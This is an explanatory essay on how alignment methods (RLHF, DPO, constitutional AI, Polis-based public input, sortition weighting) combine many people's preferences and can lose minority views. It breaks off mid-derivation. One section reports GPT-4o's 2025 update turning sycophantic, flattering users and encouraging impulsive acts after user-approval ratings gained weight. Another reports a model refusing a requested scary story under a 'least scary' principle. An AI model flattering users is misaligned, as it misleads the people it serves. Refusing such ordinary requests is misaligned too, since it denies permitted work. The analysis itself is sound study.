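# Combining many users' preferences into one model's behaviour: minority views, strength of feeling and manipulation

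## How do many people's preferences come to shape one model?

Developers first train a large language model to predict text, using a vast body of writing. After this stage, the model can continue a document but has no particular leaning towards helpful, honest or polite answers. That leaning comes from a second phase of training, in which developers collect people's judgements about how the model should answer and adjust the model to fit them. Because one model serves everybody, including people who disagree about politics, religion or how blunt a doctor should be, the second phase has to combine many judgements into one result. The procedure for doing this is a *combining rule*, or aggregation rule, and a developer can have one without having chosen it.

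Social choice theory is the mathematical study of how to combine individual preferences into collective decisions, for example by voting. The field dates from the 1950s, though parts of it go back to the eighteenth century. In the position paper *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024) argued for using it in AI development. They ask who judges a model's outputs and by what criteria, how developers combine the judgements, and how a person's stated judgement relates to what they actually prefer.

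### What participants supply

Participants may be members of a recruited panel, paid raters, or ordinary users who press a thumbs-up button. In a *comparison*, they choose the better of two answers. In a *rating*, they give a number to an answer, either overall or on a criterion such as politeness. A thumbs-up is cruder because it approves one answer without comparing it with another. Some projects ask for full rankings or written criticism, and others ask for principles, such as "do not take sides in elections", instead of judgements about answers.

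Conitzer and colleagues want a feedback format that people find natural, that reveals something about their values, and that developers can train on. Free comments meet the first two criteria but are hard to turn into training data. Sorting answers alphabetically would be easy for everyone but would reveal nothing about their values. Comparisons between answers remain the usual compromise because, as *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains, they are simple and fit easily into statistical models of choice. The same text warns that raters work under instructions and time pressure, and may reward a confident answer that is wrong.

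### From a click to a score

In the common case, a paid rater reads a prompt and two answers, then clicks on the answer they prefer. The click becomes one row in a table, containing the prompt, the preferred answer and the rejected answer. Developers use many thousands of these rows to fit a *reward model*, a neural network that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number. The standard reward model has no input identifying the rater.

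A formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952 connects the clicks to the numbers. If r(x) is the score of answer x, then

$$P(x \text{ preferred to } y)=\frac{1}{1+\exp\big(-(r(x)-r(y))\big)}.$$

Equal scores give x an even chance of being chosen, a lead of 1 gives it a 73% chance, and a lead of 2 gives it 88%. Fitting the reward model means choosing scores that make the recorded clicks as likely as possible, which *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) identifies as logistic regression on score differences. Adding ten to every score changes none of the predicted chances, because they depend only on the differences between scores. A score of 3 therefore has no meaning by itself and does not measure an amount of satisfaction.

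Suppose 100 participants compare x and y once each, and 60 choose x. The best-fitting gap between the rewards for x and y is the natural logarithm of 60/40, about 0.405. The reward model would be the same whether all 100 people are nearly indifferent, each picking x six times out of ten, or 60 would always pick x and 40 would always pick y. In *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) describe the standard reading of such data, which treats raters as interchangeable and their disagreements as noise around a shared opinion. That reading does little harm on tasks where people mostly agree, but it is false when the 100 people are judging a contested moral question.

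The formula also assumes that if x tends to beat y and y tends to beat z, then x tends to beat z. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) lists this among the assumptions that fail in practice. A group's preferences can break this pattern even when each member's preferences are consistent, as an example below shows.

### From scores to behaviour

A trained model assigns probabilities to many possible answers to each prompt, and these probabilities make up its *policy*. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), the model generates an answer, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm adjusts the policy so that high-scoring answers become more likely.

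OpenAI's InstructGPT is a well-documented, though now historical, example. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, used a screening test to hire 40 contractors. The contractors first wrote example answers to about 13,000 prompts. They then ranked the model's outputs on about 33,000 prompts, and the researchers trained a reward model on the rankings. The last stage used about 31,000 further prompts with no human labels, and the reward model scored the outputs in place of the contractors.

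Left to itself, this last stage goes wrong. A reward model is reliable only for answers resembling those that people compared, and a policy that chases the score can drift towards strange answers that the reward model overrates. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting policy. Write π₀ for the starting policy and π for the new one. Training then maximises

$$\text{average } r \;-\; \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0),$$

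where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the new probabilities have moved from the old ones, and β sets the price of moving. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give a further reason for the penalty: it preserves some variety and stops the policy from collapsing onto a single high-scoring answer. The best policy under this objective has a simple form. Each answer's new probability is proportional to its old probability times exp(r/β).

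The size of β greatly affects how often the model gives the minority's preferred answer, as the 60–40 split shows. Suppose the starting policy gives x and y equal probability and the score gap is 0.405. With β at 1, the trained model answers x 60% of the time and y 40% of the time, the same shares as among the participants. With β at 0.1, it answers x about 98% of the time. The judgements and the reward model are identical in both cases, and only the penalty for moving away from the starting policy has changed. Halpern and colleagues make the general point that a small gap in reward can shift a large amount of probability when the penalty is weak.

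*Direct preference optimisation* (DPO) reaches the same target without a separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues turned the formula for the best policy around, so that it expresses the score in terms of the policy:

$$r(x)=\beta\log\frac{\pi(x)}{\pi_0(x)}+\text{a constant for the prompt}.$$

The Bradley–Terry formula uses only differences between scores, so the constant cancels. What remains is a loss that developers can compute from the comparisons and the two policies alone. For each row in which a participant preferred x to y, it is

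$$-\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(x)}{\pi_0(x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}\right),$$

with σ standing for the same S-shaped function as in Bradley–Terry. Training lowers this loss by making x more likely and y less likely, relative to where each began. DPO saves a great deal of computing. It does nothing about disagreement, though. Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, observes that DPO inherits the combining problem whole, because it swaps an explicit score for an implicit one and leaves open whose preferences count. A related method, Kahneman–Tversky Optimization, works from answers that people marked as good or bad one at a time, which is how a thumbs-up can enter training without a rival answer to compare it with.

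### When people supply principles

The other main method uses a *constitution*, a written set of principles that developers train a model to follow. OpenAI's equivalent is its Model Spec. In the version that Anthropic researchers introduced in 2022, as Conitzer and colleagues describe it, the model first drafts an answer. A program then picks a principle from the constitution and prompts the model to revise the draft to fit it, repeating this with further principles. The prompt and the final revision become training data. Next, a language model is given a prompt, two answers and some of the principles, and indicates which answer fits the principles better. Its choices are used to train a reward model, and the remaining steps are the same as in RLHF.

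A constitution replaces many human comparisons with machine ones. This moves human disagreement to an earlier stage, when somebody has to decide which principles to include and what to do when two conflict. Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues (2026), in *AI of the People, by the People, for the People*, note that work on the method usually takes the constitution as given, which in practice may mean that a company's board decides it. They suggest treating the choice as a multi-winner election, the kind used to fill a committee, with principles as the candidates. Developers have let members of the public contribute principles in a few exercises, but most constitutions do not come from a vote.

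### Combining rules

Two ideas from voting theory recur in this subject. A *majority winner*, called a Condorcet winner in the literature, is an option that beats every other option in head-to-head majority votes. In the *Borda count*, each participant ranks the options and gives each one a point for every option ranked below it, and the highest total wins. An option's Borda score also measures how often a randomly chosen participant would prefer it to a randomly chosen rival. RLHF, which learns from such comparisons, behaves much like a Borda count under idealised conditions.

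The choice between rules can decide everything. Conitzer and colleagues give an example with 23 voters and three options, here P, Q and R.

| Voters | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | P | Q | R |
| 4 | P | R | Q |
| 9 | Q | R | P |
| 4 | R | P | Q |
| 2 | R | Q | P |

Three voting methods elect three different options from the same ballots. The Borda count elects R, with 25 points to 24 for Q and 20 for P. Instant run-off, which removes the option with the fewest first places and transfers those ballots to the voters' next choices, removes R and then elects P by 12 votes to 11. No option beats both of the others, since P beats Q by 12 to 11, Q beats R by 13 to 10, and R beats P by 15 to 8. The majorities form a cycle even though every voter has a consistent ranking. Ranked pairs breaks the cycle by discarding the narrowest victory, P's over Q, and elects Q.

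Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that a rule for combining people's rankings of three or more options must copy one fixed person's ranking if it meets four conditions: it accepts any rankings people may hold, always returns a consistent collective ranking, respects unanimous preferences, and orders any two options solely by how people order those two. Most theorists respond by giving up the last condition, which means that a third option can affect the contest between two others. For a language model, how an answer fares may therefore depend on which other answers are in the pool.

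An and Du (2026), in *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice*, describe loss functions as implicit rules for combining preferences, which fits ordinary RLHF. In the InstructGPT project, fitting one score to the judgements of 40 people settled their disagreements without a vote. Conitzer and colleagues would make this step explicit. In one of their proposals, a jury ranks the answers to each prompt, and a stated voting rule merges the rankings before anyone fits a reward model. In another, developers train a model to predict how a person with given characteristics would rate an answer, simulate ratings for a representative sample of the affected population, and combine them by a rule of their choice. The second proposal needs far fewer jurors, but it depends on accurate predictions about people the developers never asked.

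### The three-answer example

A small numerical example allows rules to be compared on equal terms. One hundred participants judge three candidate answers, A, B and C, to the same prompt. Each participant values each answer on a scale from 0 (worthless) to 1 (ideal).

| Group | Participants | Value of A | Value of B | Value of C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority | 60 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| Minority | 40 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.7 |

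Suppose people are divided on a question, and answer A gives the majority's case, B gives the minority's, and C gives both. Every majority member likes A best and every minority member likes B best, but both groups value C nearly as much. A majority member values C 0.1 less than A, and a minority member values it 0.2 less than B.

The example simplifies reality by assuming that everyone within a group feels the same, nobody makes mistakes, and a value of 0.7 means as much to one person as to another. The last assumption is strong, because people use rating scales differently and no instrument can check one person's 0.7 against another's.

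Developers normally see only people's choices between answers, not the numbers in the table. A majority member who picks A over C values A 0.1 more than C, while a minority member who picks B over A values B 0.9 more than A, but each choice becomes one row of training data with equal weight. Halpern and colleagues show that under the Bradley–Terry formula, and almost any other that links values to choices, two populations can produce identical comparison data while differing in how much total satisfaction each answer would bring. More comparisons of the same kind cannot resolve this ambiguity, because it remains even when developers know the exact percentage of people who prefer each answer in every pair.

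### Minority views, intense views and unusual ballots

Discussions of the subject often conflate three things that are separate in the example. A *minority view* is defined by how many people hold it. The forty participants out of a hundred who put B first are a minority however strongly they feel.

*Intensity* is how strongly a participant prefers one answer to another. It depends more on the pair of answers than on the person. The same minority members who strongly prefer B to A (a gap of 0.9) only mildly prefer B to C (0.2). Majorities can feel strongly too, as the sixty do in preferring A to B by 0.6. A rule that gives extra weight to intensity will therefore sometimes help a minority and sometimes help the majority against it, and a minority with weak preferences may need some other protection.

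An *unusual ballot* is one that departs from the common patterns in the data, whatever the reason. Suppose a participant chooses B over A but otherwise answers like the sixty. They may have changed their mind, clicked the wrong button, or lied to move the result. Rawat points out that raters may be inattentive, strategic or ideologically motivated, and developers cannot tell which from a row of data. Dishonest ballots can also look ordinary, since a fake participant can copy a common pattern. Developers who mistake disagreement for dishonesty when they clean their data can do real damage. A filter that removed everyone who usually disagreed with the majority on A against B would delete forty of the hundred participants in the example, all of them sincere.

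### Where a view can disappear

People might have a say in other parts of model development besides giving feedback on answers. Bachmann and colleagues go through the whole process and match its decisions to problems that social choice theorists already study.

| Decision | Matching problem in social choice |
|---|---|
| Whether to allow a use, and on what conditions | Electing a set of requirements; taking medians for numerical thresholds |
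| Which data to train on | Dividing a fixed total among types of data |
| How to label data when annotators disagree | Voting on one label, or keeping the spread of labels |
| Which architecture and training settings to use | Electing a single winner, or only giving groups a veto |
| Which values to train towards | Electing several principles |
| Which sources and principles to apply in use | Dividing a total; approvals and vetoes |

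They offer a conceptual map but don't test it with an experiment. They also leave open who should count as a stakeholder at each point, which may be the hardest part. Still, the map corrects a view that is often too narrow. A vote on the model's tone does little for people who object to the use itself if nobody consulted them about that.

A view can drop out at five points along the path of a single judgement, and the first is recruitment. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that InstructGPT followed the preferences of "a specific group of people", mostly their contractors and researchers. They also tested the model on contractors who had supplied no training data, and these preferred it to the older GPT-3 at about the same rate as those who had. That is decent evidence that the model had not merely learned its trainers' quirks, but much weaker evidence about the preferences of people unlike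 any of the contractors. Ouyang and colleagues called for work on broader groups and on questions where people disagree.

The questions asked also affect the result, because participants can choose only among the answers they are shown. If a developer samples answers A and B but never C, the votes cannot show that both groups would accept C. The instructions matter too, because a rater who must pick the more "helpful" answer may have no way to record that both are offensive.

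The next step is to combine the labels. According to Halpern and colleagues, when several raters label the same pair of responses, many prominent projects keep only the majority's choice before fitting a model, though the reward model doesn't require this. A 60 to 40 split is then recorded as if it were 100 to 0. A well-known alternative is to keep the proportions as "soft labels", and Bachmann and colleagues cite several settings in which this improved predictions.

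Training can lose a view that survived all of this. A weak penalty concentrates the policy on the leading answer, as the earlier arithmetic showed. The reward model is also a single function that scores every answer to every prompt, so raising one score can change others. Halpern and colleagues recount a theorem by Ge and colleagues about reward models that add up fixed features of an answer. For some sets of answers and participants, the fitted model ranks a pair of answers in the opposite order to the one every participant chose. Since even a unanimous preference can be reversed, a 40% minority can hardly count on its preference being preserved. The theorem does not establish how often such reversals happen.

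The last place is the developer's own review, where staff decide which data to discard, whether the trained model meets its targets, and whether to release it. Some discretion is unavoidable, since a threshold that looked clear at the outset can prove ambiguous once results arrive. Conitzer and colleagues point out that people answer inconsistently and fall into known biases, so a developer might reasonably want to correct their judgements towards what they "really" value. But the same power would let a developer remove feedback that was merely inconvenient, and a participant looking at the finished model could not tell the difference.

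## What have developers done with public input so far?

Since 2023, a few developers have asked members of the public how a model should behave, instead of leaving this to paid raters and their own staff. OpenAI first gave ten teams from around the world $100,000 each to develop tools for the collective control of AI systems, according to The Decoder. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, trained an experimental model on rules written by members of the public. OpenAI later surveyed people in 19 countries and changed its Model Spec in response. Both companies published enough detail to trace a participant's view through the process and see where it can be lost.

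### A constitution from 1,002 Americans

Anthropic ran its experiment in 2023 with the Collective Intelligence Project (CIP), a San Francisco organisation that works on public input into AI. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth and colleagues, 2024) describes the experiment in detail. A survey company recruited 1,002 adults to match the US population by age, gender, income and geography. The company's tools did not track race, so the researchers could not match the sample by race.

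The researchers used two screening questions to admit only people who had recently read news about generative AI and had also discussed it with friends or family. They added this filter because pilots without it produced confused and off-topic statements. They assumed it would not bias the sample much, since 58% of Americans had heard of or used ChatGPT by March 2023. But the filter required more than having heard of ChatGPT, and it excluded people who take little interest in AI but may still have to deal with it.

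Participants used Polis, an open-source web application for collecting opinions. It shows people one statement at a time, such as "The AI should not be threatening or aggressive", and they agree, disagree or pass. They can also add statements for others to vote on. The researchers let people add statements only after casting 30 votes, to discourage duplicates and nonsense. The researchers supplied 21 starting statements, seven of which drew on Anthropic's existing constitution.

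The participants contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes, or about 38 each. (The published average of 34 per person is the number of votes divided by the number of statements.) CIP alone then moderated the statements, using criteria it had agreed with Anthropic in advance, and kept 275. Many of the exclusions were routine, such as duplicates and gibberish, but others depended on a judgment about what a constitution is for. The moderators removed "The AI should report illegal activity" because a chatbot had no means of doing so, and also removed a proposal to keep AI away from people with criminal records. Anthropic's *Collective Constitutional AI* (2023), a post published before the paper, concedes that reasonable people could disagree with such decisions.

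### How Polis finds agreement between groups

Polis groups participants by their votes alone, without information about who they are or what the statements mean. Small, Bjorkegren and colleagues (2021) describe the method in *Polis*. The software records an agreement as +1, a disagreement as −1 and a pass as 0, in a table with a row for each participant and a column for each statement. Almost no one votes on every statement, so the software fills each gap with the average vote on that statement. It drops participants who voted fewer than seven times.

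Next, principal component analysis, a standard technique for compressing many columns of numbers into a few, places each participant on a two-dimensional map where people who vote alike are close together. A clustering algorithm then divides the map into two to five groups, choosing the number that makes the groups most compact and distinct. It divided the 1,002 Americans into two groups.

An earlier Polis exercise in Taiwan was about whether and how to regulate the ride-hailing company Uber. The 1,238 participants who remained after filtering split into a group that favoured Uber and a group that opposed it, but both groups wanted drivers to carry liability insurance. Responses depended heavily on how a statement was worded. Uber's opponents tended to reject a claim that taxi drivers "have bad manners", but they did not dispute that taxi services could improve.

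To find such common ground, Polis calculates a score called *group-aware consensus*. For each group, it estimates the chance that a member would agree with a statement, and it multiplies the estimates together:

$$\text{score}(s)=\prod_{\text{groups } g}\frac{1+\text{agreements in } g}{2+\text{votes in } g}$$

Votes here include disagreements and passes. The added 1 and 2 set the estimate at one half when nobody in a group has voted, and they have little effect once many people have. Because the formula multiplies the groups' estimates, low support in any one group lowers the whole score.

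Suppose that Polis has correctly identified the majority of 60 and the minority of 40 from the three-answer example, and that everyone votes on three statements.

| Main source of support | Majority agreeing (of 60) | Minority agreeing (of 40) | Total | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority | 60 | 14 | 74 | 61/62 × 15/42 ≈ 0.35 |
| Both groups | 42 | 28 | 70 | 43/62 × 29/42 ≈ 0.48 |
| Minority | 10 | 40 | 50 | 11/62 × 41/42 ≈ 0.17 |

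A simple count would rank the statement with 74 supporters first. Group-aware consensus ranks the one with 70 first, because 70% of each group supports it. This helps the minority when the majority wants something most of the minority rejects, but it does not help the minority advance its own demands. The last statement scores lowest even though half of all participants support it, including every member of the minority.

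The same formula gives a good result for the three candidate answers if participants agree with any answer they value at 0.5 or more. Everyone then agrees with answer C, which gives both sides' case, and it scores 0.96, while A and B each score about 0.02. C would get no votes if only first choices were counted. But the result depends on the threshold people use for agreeing. If they agreed only with answers they valued at 0.65 or more, the majority, who value C at 0.6, would reject it, and its score would also fall to about 0.02. An agree vote does not record how far an answer exceeds the threshold. Small and colleagues planned to let participants mark a statement as important to them, which would capture some of that information.

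A view also has to be common enough to form its own group. Suppose five of the sixty majority members object fiercely to a statement that the other 95 participants support. Polis would still count the five as part of the majority group, and the statement would score 56/62 × 41/42, or 0.88. With only two groups for 1,002 people, a distinctive view held by 50 of them could easily have gone unnoticed within a much larger group.

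### From votes to a trained model

No particular score marks the point at which a statement deserves a place in a constitution, so Huang and colleagues based their cut-off on length. They counted 95 distinct ideas in Anthropic's existing constitution, which they call the Standard constitution, and took the highest-scoring public statements until they had the same number. They matched its length because Anthropic's training method had worked with a document of that size. The resulting cut-off was 0.723. With two groups, a statement reaches that score if about 85% of each group agrees. The median score was 0.70, so more than half of the moderated statements were excluded.

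Some of these had little support anywhere, including "AI should have emotion" and a proposal not to train AI on the principles of diversity, equity and inclusion. Others divided the two groups. One statement put the common good above individual preferences and rights, and another put individual liberty above collective welfare. Neither made it into the constitution, so the model received no rule on which should come first, although users could still ask it questions that depend on the answer.

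The researchers then merged similar statements and reworded them as instructions beginning "Choose the response that", which left 75 principles, compared with 58 in the Standard constitution. Merging meant that an idea counted once however many people had proposed it. Anthropic acknowledged that keeping the duplicates would in some sense have "better preserved majority opinions", and said it was unsure it had made the right choice. The researchers also gave every principle the same weight, though they thought some probably mattered more to people than others.

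About half the concepts in the public constitution also appear in Anthropic's. The public version puts more emphasis on objectivity and on making answers accessible to people with disabilities. The accessibility principle favours a minority but still passed a filter for broad agreement. Principles like this can pass when enough people outside the minority share its concern.

To see what difference the constitution made, the researchers trained two models with the same data and settings, changing only the principles. The Public model showed less social bias than the Standard model in all nine categories of a stereotype test. Other differences were small.

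| Measure | Public model | Standard model |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge and language test (MMLU) | 72.3% | 72.4% |
| School mathematics test (GSM8K) | 85.6% | 85.2% |
| Helpfulness, from human comparisons (Elo) | 6 | 8 |
| Harmlessness, from human comparisons (Elo) | 0 | 22 |

The Elo scale converts wins and losses into scores, and a gap of 22 points means the higher-scoring model would win about 53% of comparisons. Huang and colleagues call the harmlessness gap only just statistically significant, whereas Anthropic's earlier post reported no significant difference. The paper labels the result "harmfulness" in its table but "harmlessness" in its text, so it is not entirely clear which model was less harmful.

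In a test of political opinions, the Public model's answers to survey questions resembled Americans' answers slightly less than the Standard model's did, by 2 to 3 percentage points across the political spectrum. The researchers think this is because the Public model had learned principles about impartiality and so declined to give an opinion more often. People with strong political views may still want a chatbot to keep out of politics, so a model that follows their rules won't necessarily answer survey questions as they would.

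The principles also had effects that participants may not have foreseen. When a user asked for a very scary story about death, the Public model refused and the Standard model wrote one. The public constitution includes an instruction to choose the "least scary" response. That rule is easy to agree with in the abstract, but participants saw no examples of how it would affect a request for a scary story. Huang and colleagues suggest showing people such examples in future.

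Technical choices outside the constitution also mattered. The training data on harmlessness initially had so much weight that both models could answer "hey" with an apology, so the researchers reduced it. They also trained both models on the same prompts, which Anthropic later called "likely a mistake" because some public principles had little bearing on those prompts. They had no direct way to measure how well either model followed its constitution. The experiment is decent evidence that a developer can train a working model on publicly written principles, but much weaker evidence that the model did what the public wanted. CIP still called the project a success and hoped that communities elsewhere would use similar techniques to train models for their own cultures and needs.

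### OpenAI's survey of 2025

*Collective alignment* (2025) reports a survey in which OpenAI asked about 1,000 people in 19 countries to judge answers instead of rules. About a third of them lived in the United States. All could read English, and they could explain their choices in their native language. OpenAI selected prompts for which the best answer is a matter of opinion, and participants ranked four answers to each. Three of the answers covered a range of realistic opinions about how to respond, and the fourth came from GPT-4o, one of OpenAI's models. Participants also gave their reasons, scored a list of criteria and wrote their own. Each person reviewed between 5 and 20 prompts.

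This avoids the difficulty with the scary story, because participants react to actual behaviour, but somebody must then work out which rule a ranking supports. A person might put an answer last because it was preachy, wrong or too long. The written reasons help, but OpenAI acknowledges that moving from remarks about one conversation to a general rule "is not an exact science".

OpenAI compared people's rankings of answers with its Model Spec by having GPT-5 Thinking rank the same answers according to the Spec. Participants agreed with the model's rankings about 80% of the time on average. Agreement was high on honesty, humility, fairness and objectivity. Disagreements were concentrated in political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

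An average agreement of 80% could mean that every participant disagreed with the ranker on one judgement in five, or that a fifth of the participants disagreed with it almost every time. The first would suggest ordinary differences of taste, while the second would suggest that the Model Spec serves a minority badly. OpenAI points out that the ranker had already been trained on human preference data, which probably influenced how it read the Spec. Some of the agreement may come from that training rather than from the document.

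OpenAI tried two ways of turning the disagreements into proposals. In one, a reasoning model looked for patterns in them, drafted changes to the Spec, and kept those that brought the ranker's judgments closer to the participants'. In the other, a researcher read the participants' responses and drafted changes, and a model checked whether the participants' written reasons supported those changes. The second approach was slower but caught things the first missed. For example, in one conversation, a researcher inferred that participants would value attention to indirect signs of suicidal intent.

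The automated approach tends to favour common views because it searches for higher overall agreement, which rises when a change pleases many participants and displeases a few. OpenAI said that the work focused on preferences "shared across the crowd" and left disagreements among participants to future research. Anthropic's project had also filtered for agreement, but its score at least penalised statements that one of the two groups disliked.

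OpenAI's staff then adopted some of the proposals, deferred some and rejected others. They distinguished clarifications, where participants wanted what the Spec already intended, from changes of principle. They were less willing to change the Spec's highest-ranking rules, especially those at platform level.

Some of OpenAI's reasons for caution are strong. Participants judged one answer at a time, and an answer that is harmless in a single conversation may not be harmless when given to millions of people. Someone could reasonably approve of a model writing a persuasive political message for one user without having considered targeted persuasion on a mass scale. OpenAI makes a similar point about erotica, where participants did not have to weigh children's safety or emotional reliance on the model. But these reasons for overruling participants are also reasons to ask them better questions.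 OpenAI agrees that future surveys should give people more context and time to deliberate. In this survey, it did not check with participants that the final proposals matched what they had meant.

### When users' approval misled OpenAI

Thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback from ordinary users is cheap to collect and plentiful, but it comes only from users who choose to give it and doesn't include their reasons. These users are also judging answers to their own questions, not how the model should treat everybody.

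In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made the model more prone to *sycophancy*: it flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fed their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains what the company thinks went wrong. During reinforcement learning, OpenAI scores each answer with several reward signals, for things such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answer. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes this and other changes together weakened the main signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

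This can happen without anyone deciding to reward flattery. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the main signal scores an honest answer 1 point above a flattering one, while users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings score the flattering answer 1.5 points above the honest one. If the main signal has 90% of the weight and the ratings have the rest, the honest answer leads by 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 1.5, or 0.75. If the main signal's weight falls to 50%, the flattering answer leads by 0.25. The developer has changed only how much users' opinions count, which is a choice about how to combine preferences.

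Before the release, some expert testers told OpenAI that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. But the company had no test for sycophancy in its release process, its other tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. OpenAI sided with the users, which it later called "the wrong call". It finished releasing the update on 25 April and began withdrawing it three days later. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and would give more weight to long-term satisfaction.

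OpenAI's explanation is plausible but preliminary. The company combined several changes in one update, including changes to how the model used its memory of past conversations, and did not publish an experiment that separated their effects. The case is still a useful contrast with the panels, because the 2025 survey asked people to compare four answers and give reasons, often about somebody else's problem. People are less likely to enjoy flattery when it is addressed to a stranger. Collecting more thumbs-up votes would not have solved the problem, because the votes measured how much users liked answers addressed to them.

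### Does it matter who is asked?

Even a well-designed question can give a skewed result if the wrong mix of people answers it. Sana, Wu and Wells (2026), in *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF*, tested a remedy that they call Democratic Preference Optimization, or DemPO. It borrows *sortition*, the random selection of people for a public task, which organisers use to fill citizens' assemblies. (Random selection can also make it harder for fake participants to get in.)

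The experiment needed data that recorded who had made each judgement, which few public datasets do. The researchers used PRISM, which Kirk and colleagues published in 2024. It contains people's conversations with language models, the scores they gave to different answers, and details such as their age, religion and education. The researchers turned every difference in score, however small, into a comparison, so they did not use the information about how strongly people preferred one answer to another. After cleaning, 57,750 comparisons from 1,394 participants remained.

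They then set quotas so that a panel would resemble the US adult population on seven characteristics: ethnicity, religion, marital status, education, employment, gender and age. The largest panel that could meet the quotas had 145 members. Many different panels of that size met them, so an algorithm set up a lottery among the panels. It made the lowest chance any person had of being selected as high as possible, then did the same for the next lowest, and so on. A cruder method might almost never select people with rare combinations of characteristics.

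Sana and colleagues used the lottery in two ways. For the *Hard Panel*, they drew one panel and trained only on the judgements of its 145 members. For the *Soft Panel*, they kept everybody's judgements but weighted each participant by their chance of selection. If πᵢ is that chance for participant i, Lᵢ is the model's average training loss on that participant's comparisons, and k is the size of the panel, the Soft Panel minimises

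$$\frac{1}{k}\sum_i \pi_i L_i.$$

This equals the average of the Hard Panel's objective over all the panels that the lottery might draw.

Weighting participants can correct a minority's share of the comparisons, but it doesn't change how the combining rule treats that minority. In the three-answer example, suppose a developer recruits 80 people who think like the majority and 20 who think like the minority, although the population divides 60 to 40. A representative panel of ten would have six places for the 80 and four for the 20, so each of the 80 has a 7.5% chance of selection and each of the 20 has a 20% chance. Weighting people by those chances gives the two groups 60% and 40% of the total influence, but answer A still beats both B and C by 60 to 40.

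To test the method, the researchers trained versions of Meta's Llama models with up to 8 billion parameters. GPT-5.2 wrote 40 questions for each of the 75 principles in Anthropic's public constitution and judged which model's answers fitted the principles best. The Hard Panel model ranked first, followed by a model trained on 230 participants whom PRISM marks as representative of the United States, then the Soft Panel model, and then one trained on everyone without weighting. With the largest Llama model, the Hard Panel version beat the unweighted one in 61.8% of judgements, and the Soft Panel version beat it in 52.0%.

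The gap between 61.8% and 52.0% is a reason for caution, because the two methods pursue the same objective on average and fair representation alone cannot easily explain it. The researchers drew a single panel, which may have been a lucky one, and their confidence intervals reflect variation between questions, not between panels. They also gave each model the same number of training steps, so the unweighted model went through its data twice while the Hard Panel model went through its much smaller set about 20 times. When they shortened the Hard Panel's training to allow for its larger updates, the order of the models stayed the same and the gaps shrank a little. That check helps, but it does not show how well a model trained on a different panel would have done.

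The Soft Panel's small advantage is probably the better guide to the effect of demographic weighting. But it may also reflect a second change, because the Soft Panel stopped people who had supplied many comparisons from counting for more than people who had supplied few.

The panel is also less representative of the United States than its quotas suggest. Only 56 of its 145 members were in the American part of the PRISM study, and 27 were in the British part. The quotas treated each characteristic separately, so a panel could have the right number of women and of pensioners but hardly any female pensioners. Sana and colleagues accept that demographic quotas are imperfect stand-ins for values. Their benchmark was also a constitution that left out the statements on which Anthropic's two groups disagreed, so it is a poor test of whether a method preserves minority views.

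### Who makes the final decision

In both companies' exercises, the developer decided how to use the public's input. Anthropic's participants voted on statements, but not on the merged and reworded principles or on the cut-off. At the time, Claude itself used a constitution that Anthropic's employees had curated. OpenAI's participants ranked answers, and its staff decided what the rankings meant and whether to act on them. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025) also attributes an earlier revision, from February of that year, to outside feedback and the company's own research.

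There is a good case for letting a developer refuse some proposals. The GPT-4o episode shows the risk of putting users' approval ahead of testers' doubts, and OpenAI concluded from it that interpreting feedback correctly was "ultimately our responsibility". A proposal that is popular in a survey may also be unlawful or harm people outside the sample.

The argument against developer-run public input is that the same company writes the rules, chooses the questions, builds the tool that measures agreement, and then judges the proposals. It may also have a commercial interest in the outcome.

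Publishing the evidence reduces this problem. Anthropic and CIP released their data and code, so anyone can apply a different cut-off and see which principles would have made it into the constitution. OpenAI released its participants' judgements and discussed proposals it had not adopted. Outsiders can use this material to criticise the developers' decisions but not to overturn them.

OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* presents collective alignment as a way to help "keep humanity in control of how AI is used". The 2023 and 2025 exercises consulted participants but did not give them control. Participants would have had some control if they could have approved or rejected the final text, or if the developer had committed in advance to adopting any proposal that passed a stated threshold.

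## Why can pooling everyone's comparisons hide a minority?

The public exercises combined people's views in a visible step. Polis multiplied the groups' estimates, and OpenAI's staff sorted through proposals. Ordinary RLHF has no such step. Developers pool everyone's comparisons and fit one reward model to them, but that model still has to rank the answers. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) derives the ranking it produces.

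"Distributional Preference Learning: Understanding and Accounting for Hidden Context in RLHF" uses the term *hidden context* for anything that influences a participant's choice but is not an input to the reward model, such as the participant's identity, their instructions or a careless mistake. It gives the example of a chatbot that helps American students apply to college. Most of its users come from richer families and prefer answers that leave out the Pell Grant, an aid programme for low-income students. Training on their comparisons makes the chatbot mention the grant less. This is slightly more convenient for most users, but a poorer student may never learn how to afford college.

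### Why the fitted ranking is a Borda count

Take one prompt with several candidate answers. Write p(x, y) for the share of comparisons between x and y that x wins, and r(x) for the score of x. The Bradley–Terry formula predicts that x beats y with probability σ(r(x) − r(y)), where σ is the formula's S-shaped function, as before. Fitting adjusts the scores until no small change would make the recorded choices more likely. For the score of x, this happens when

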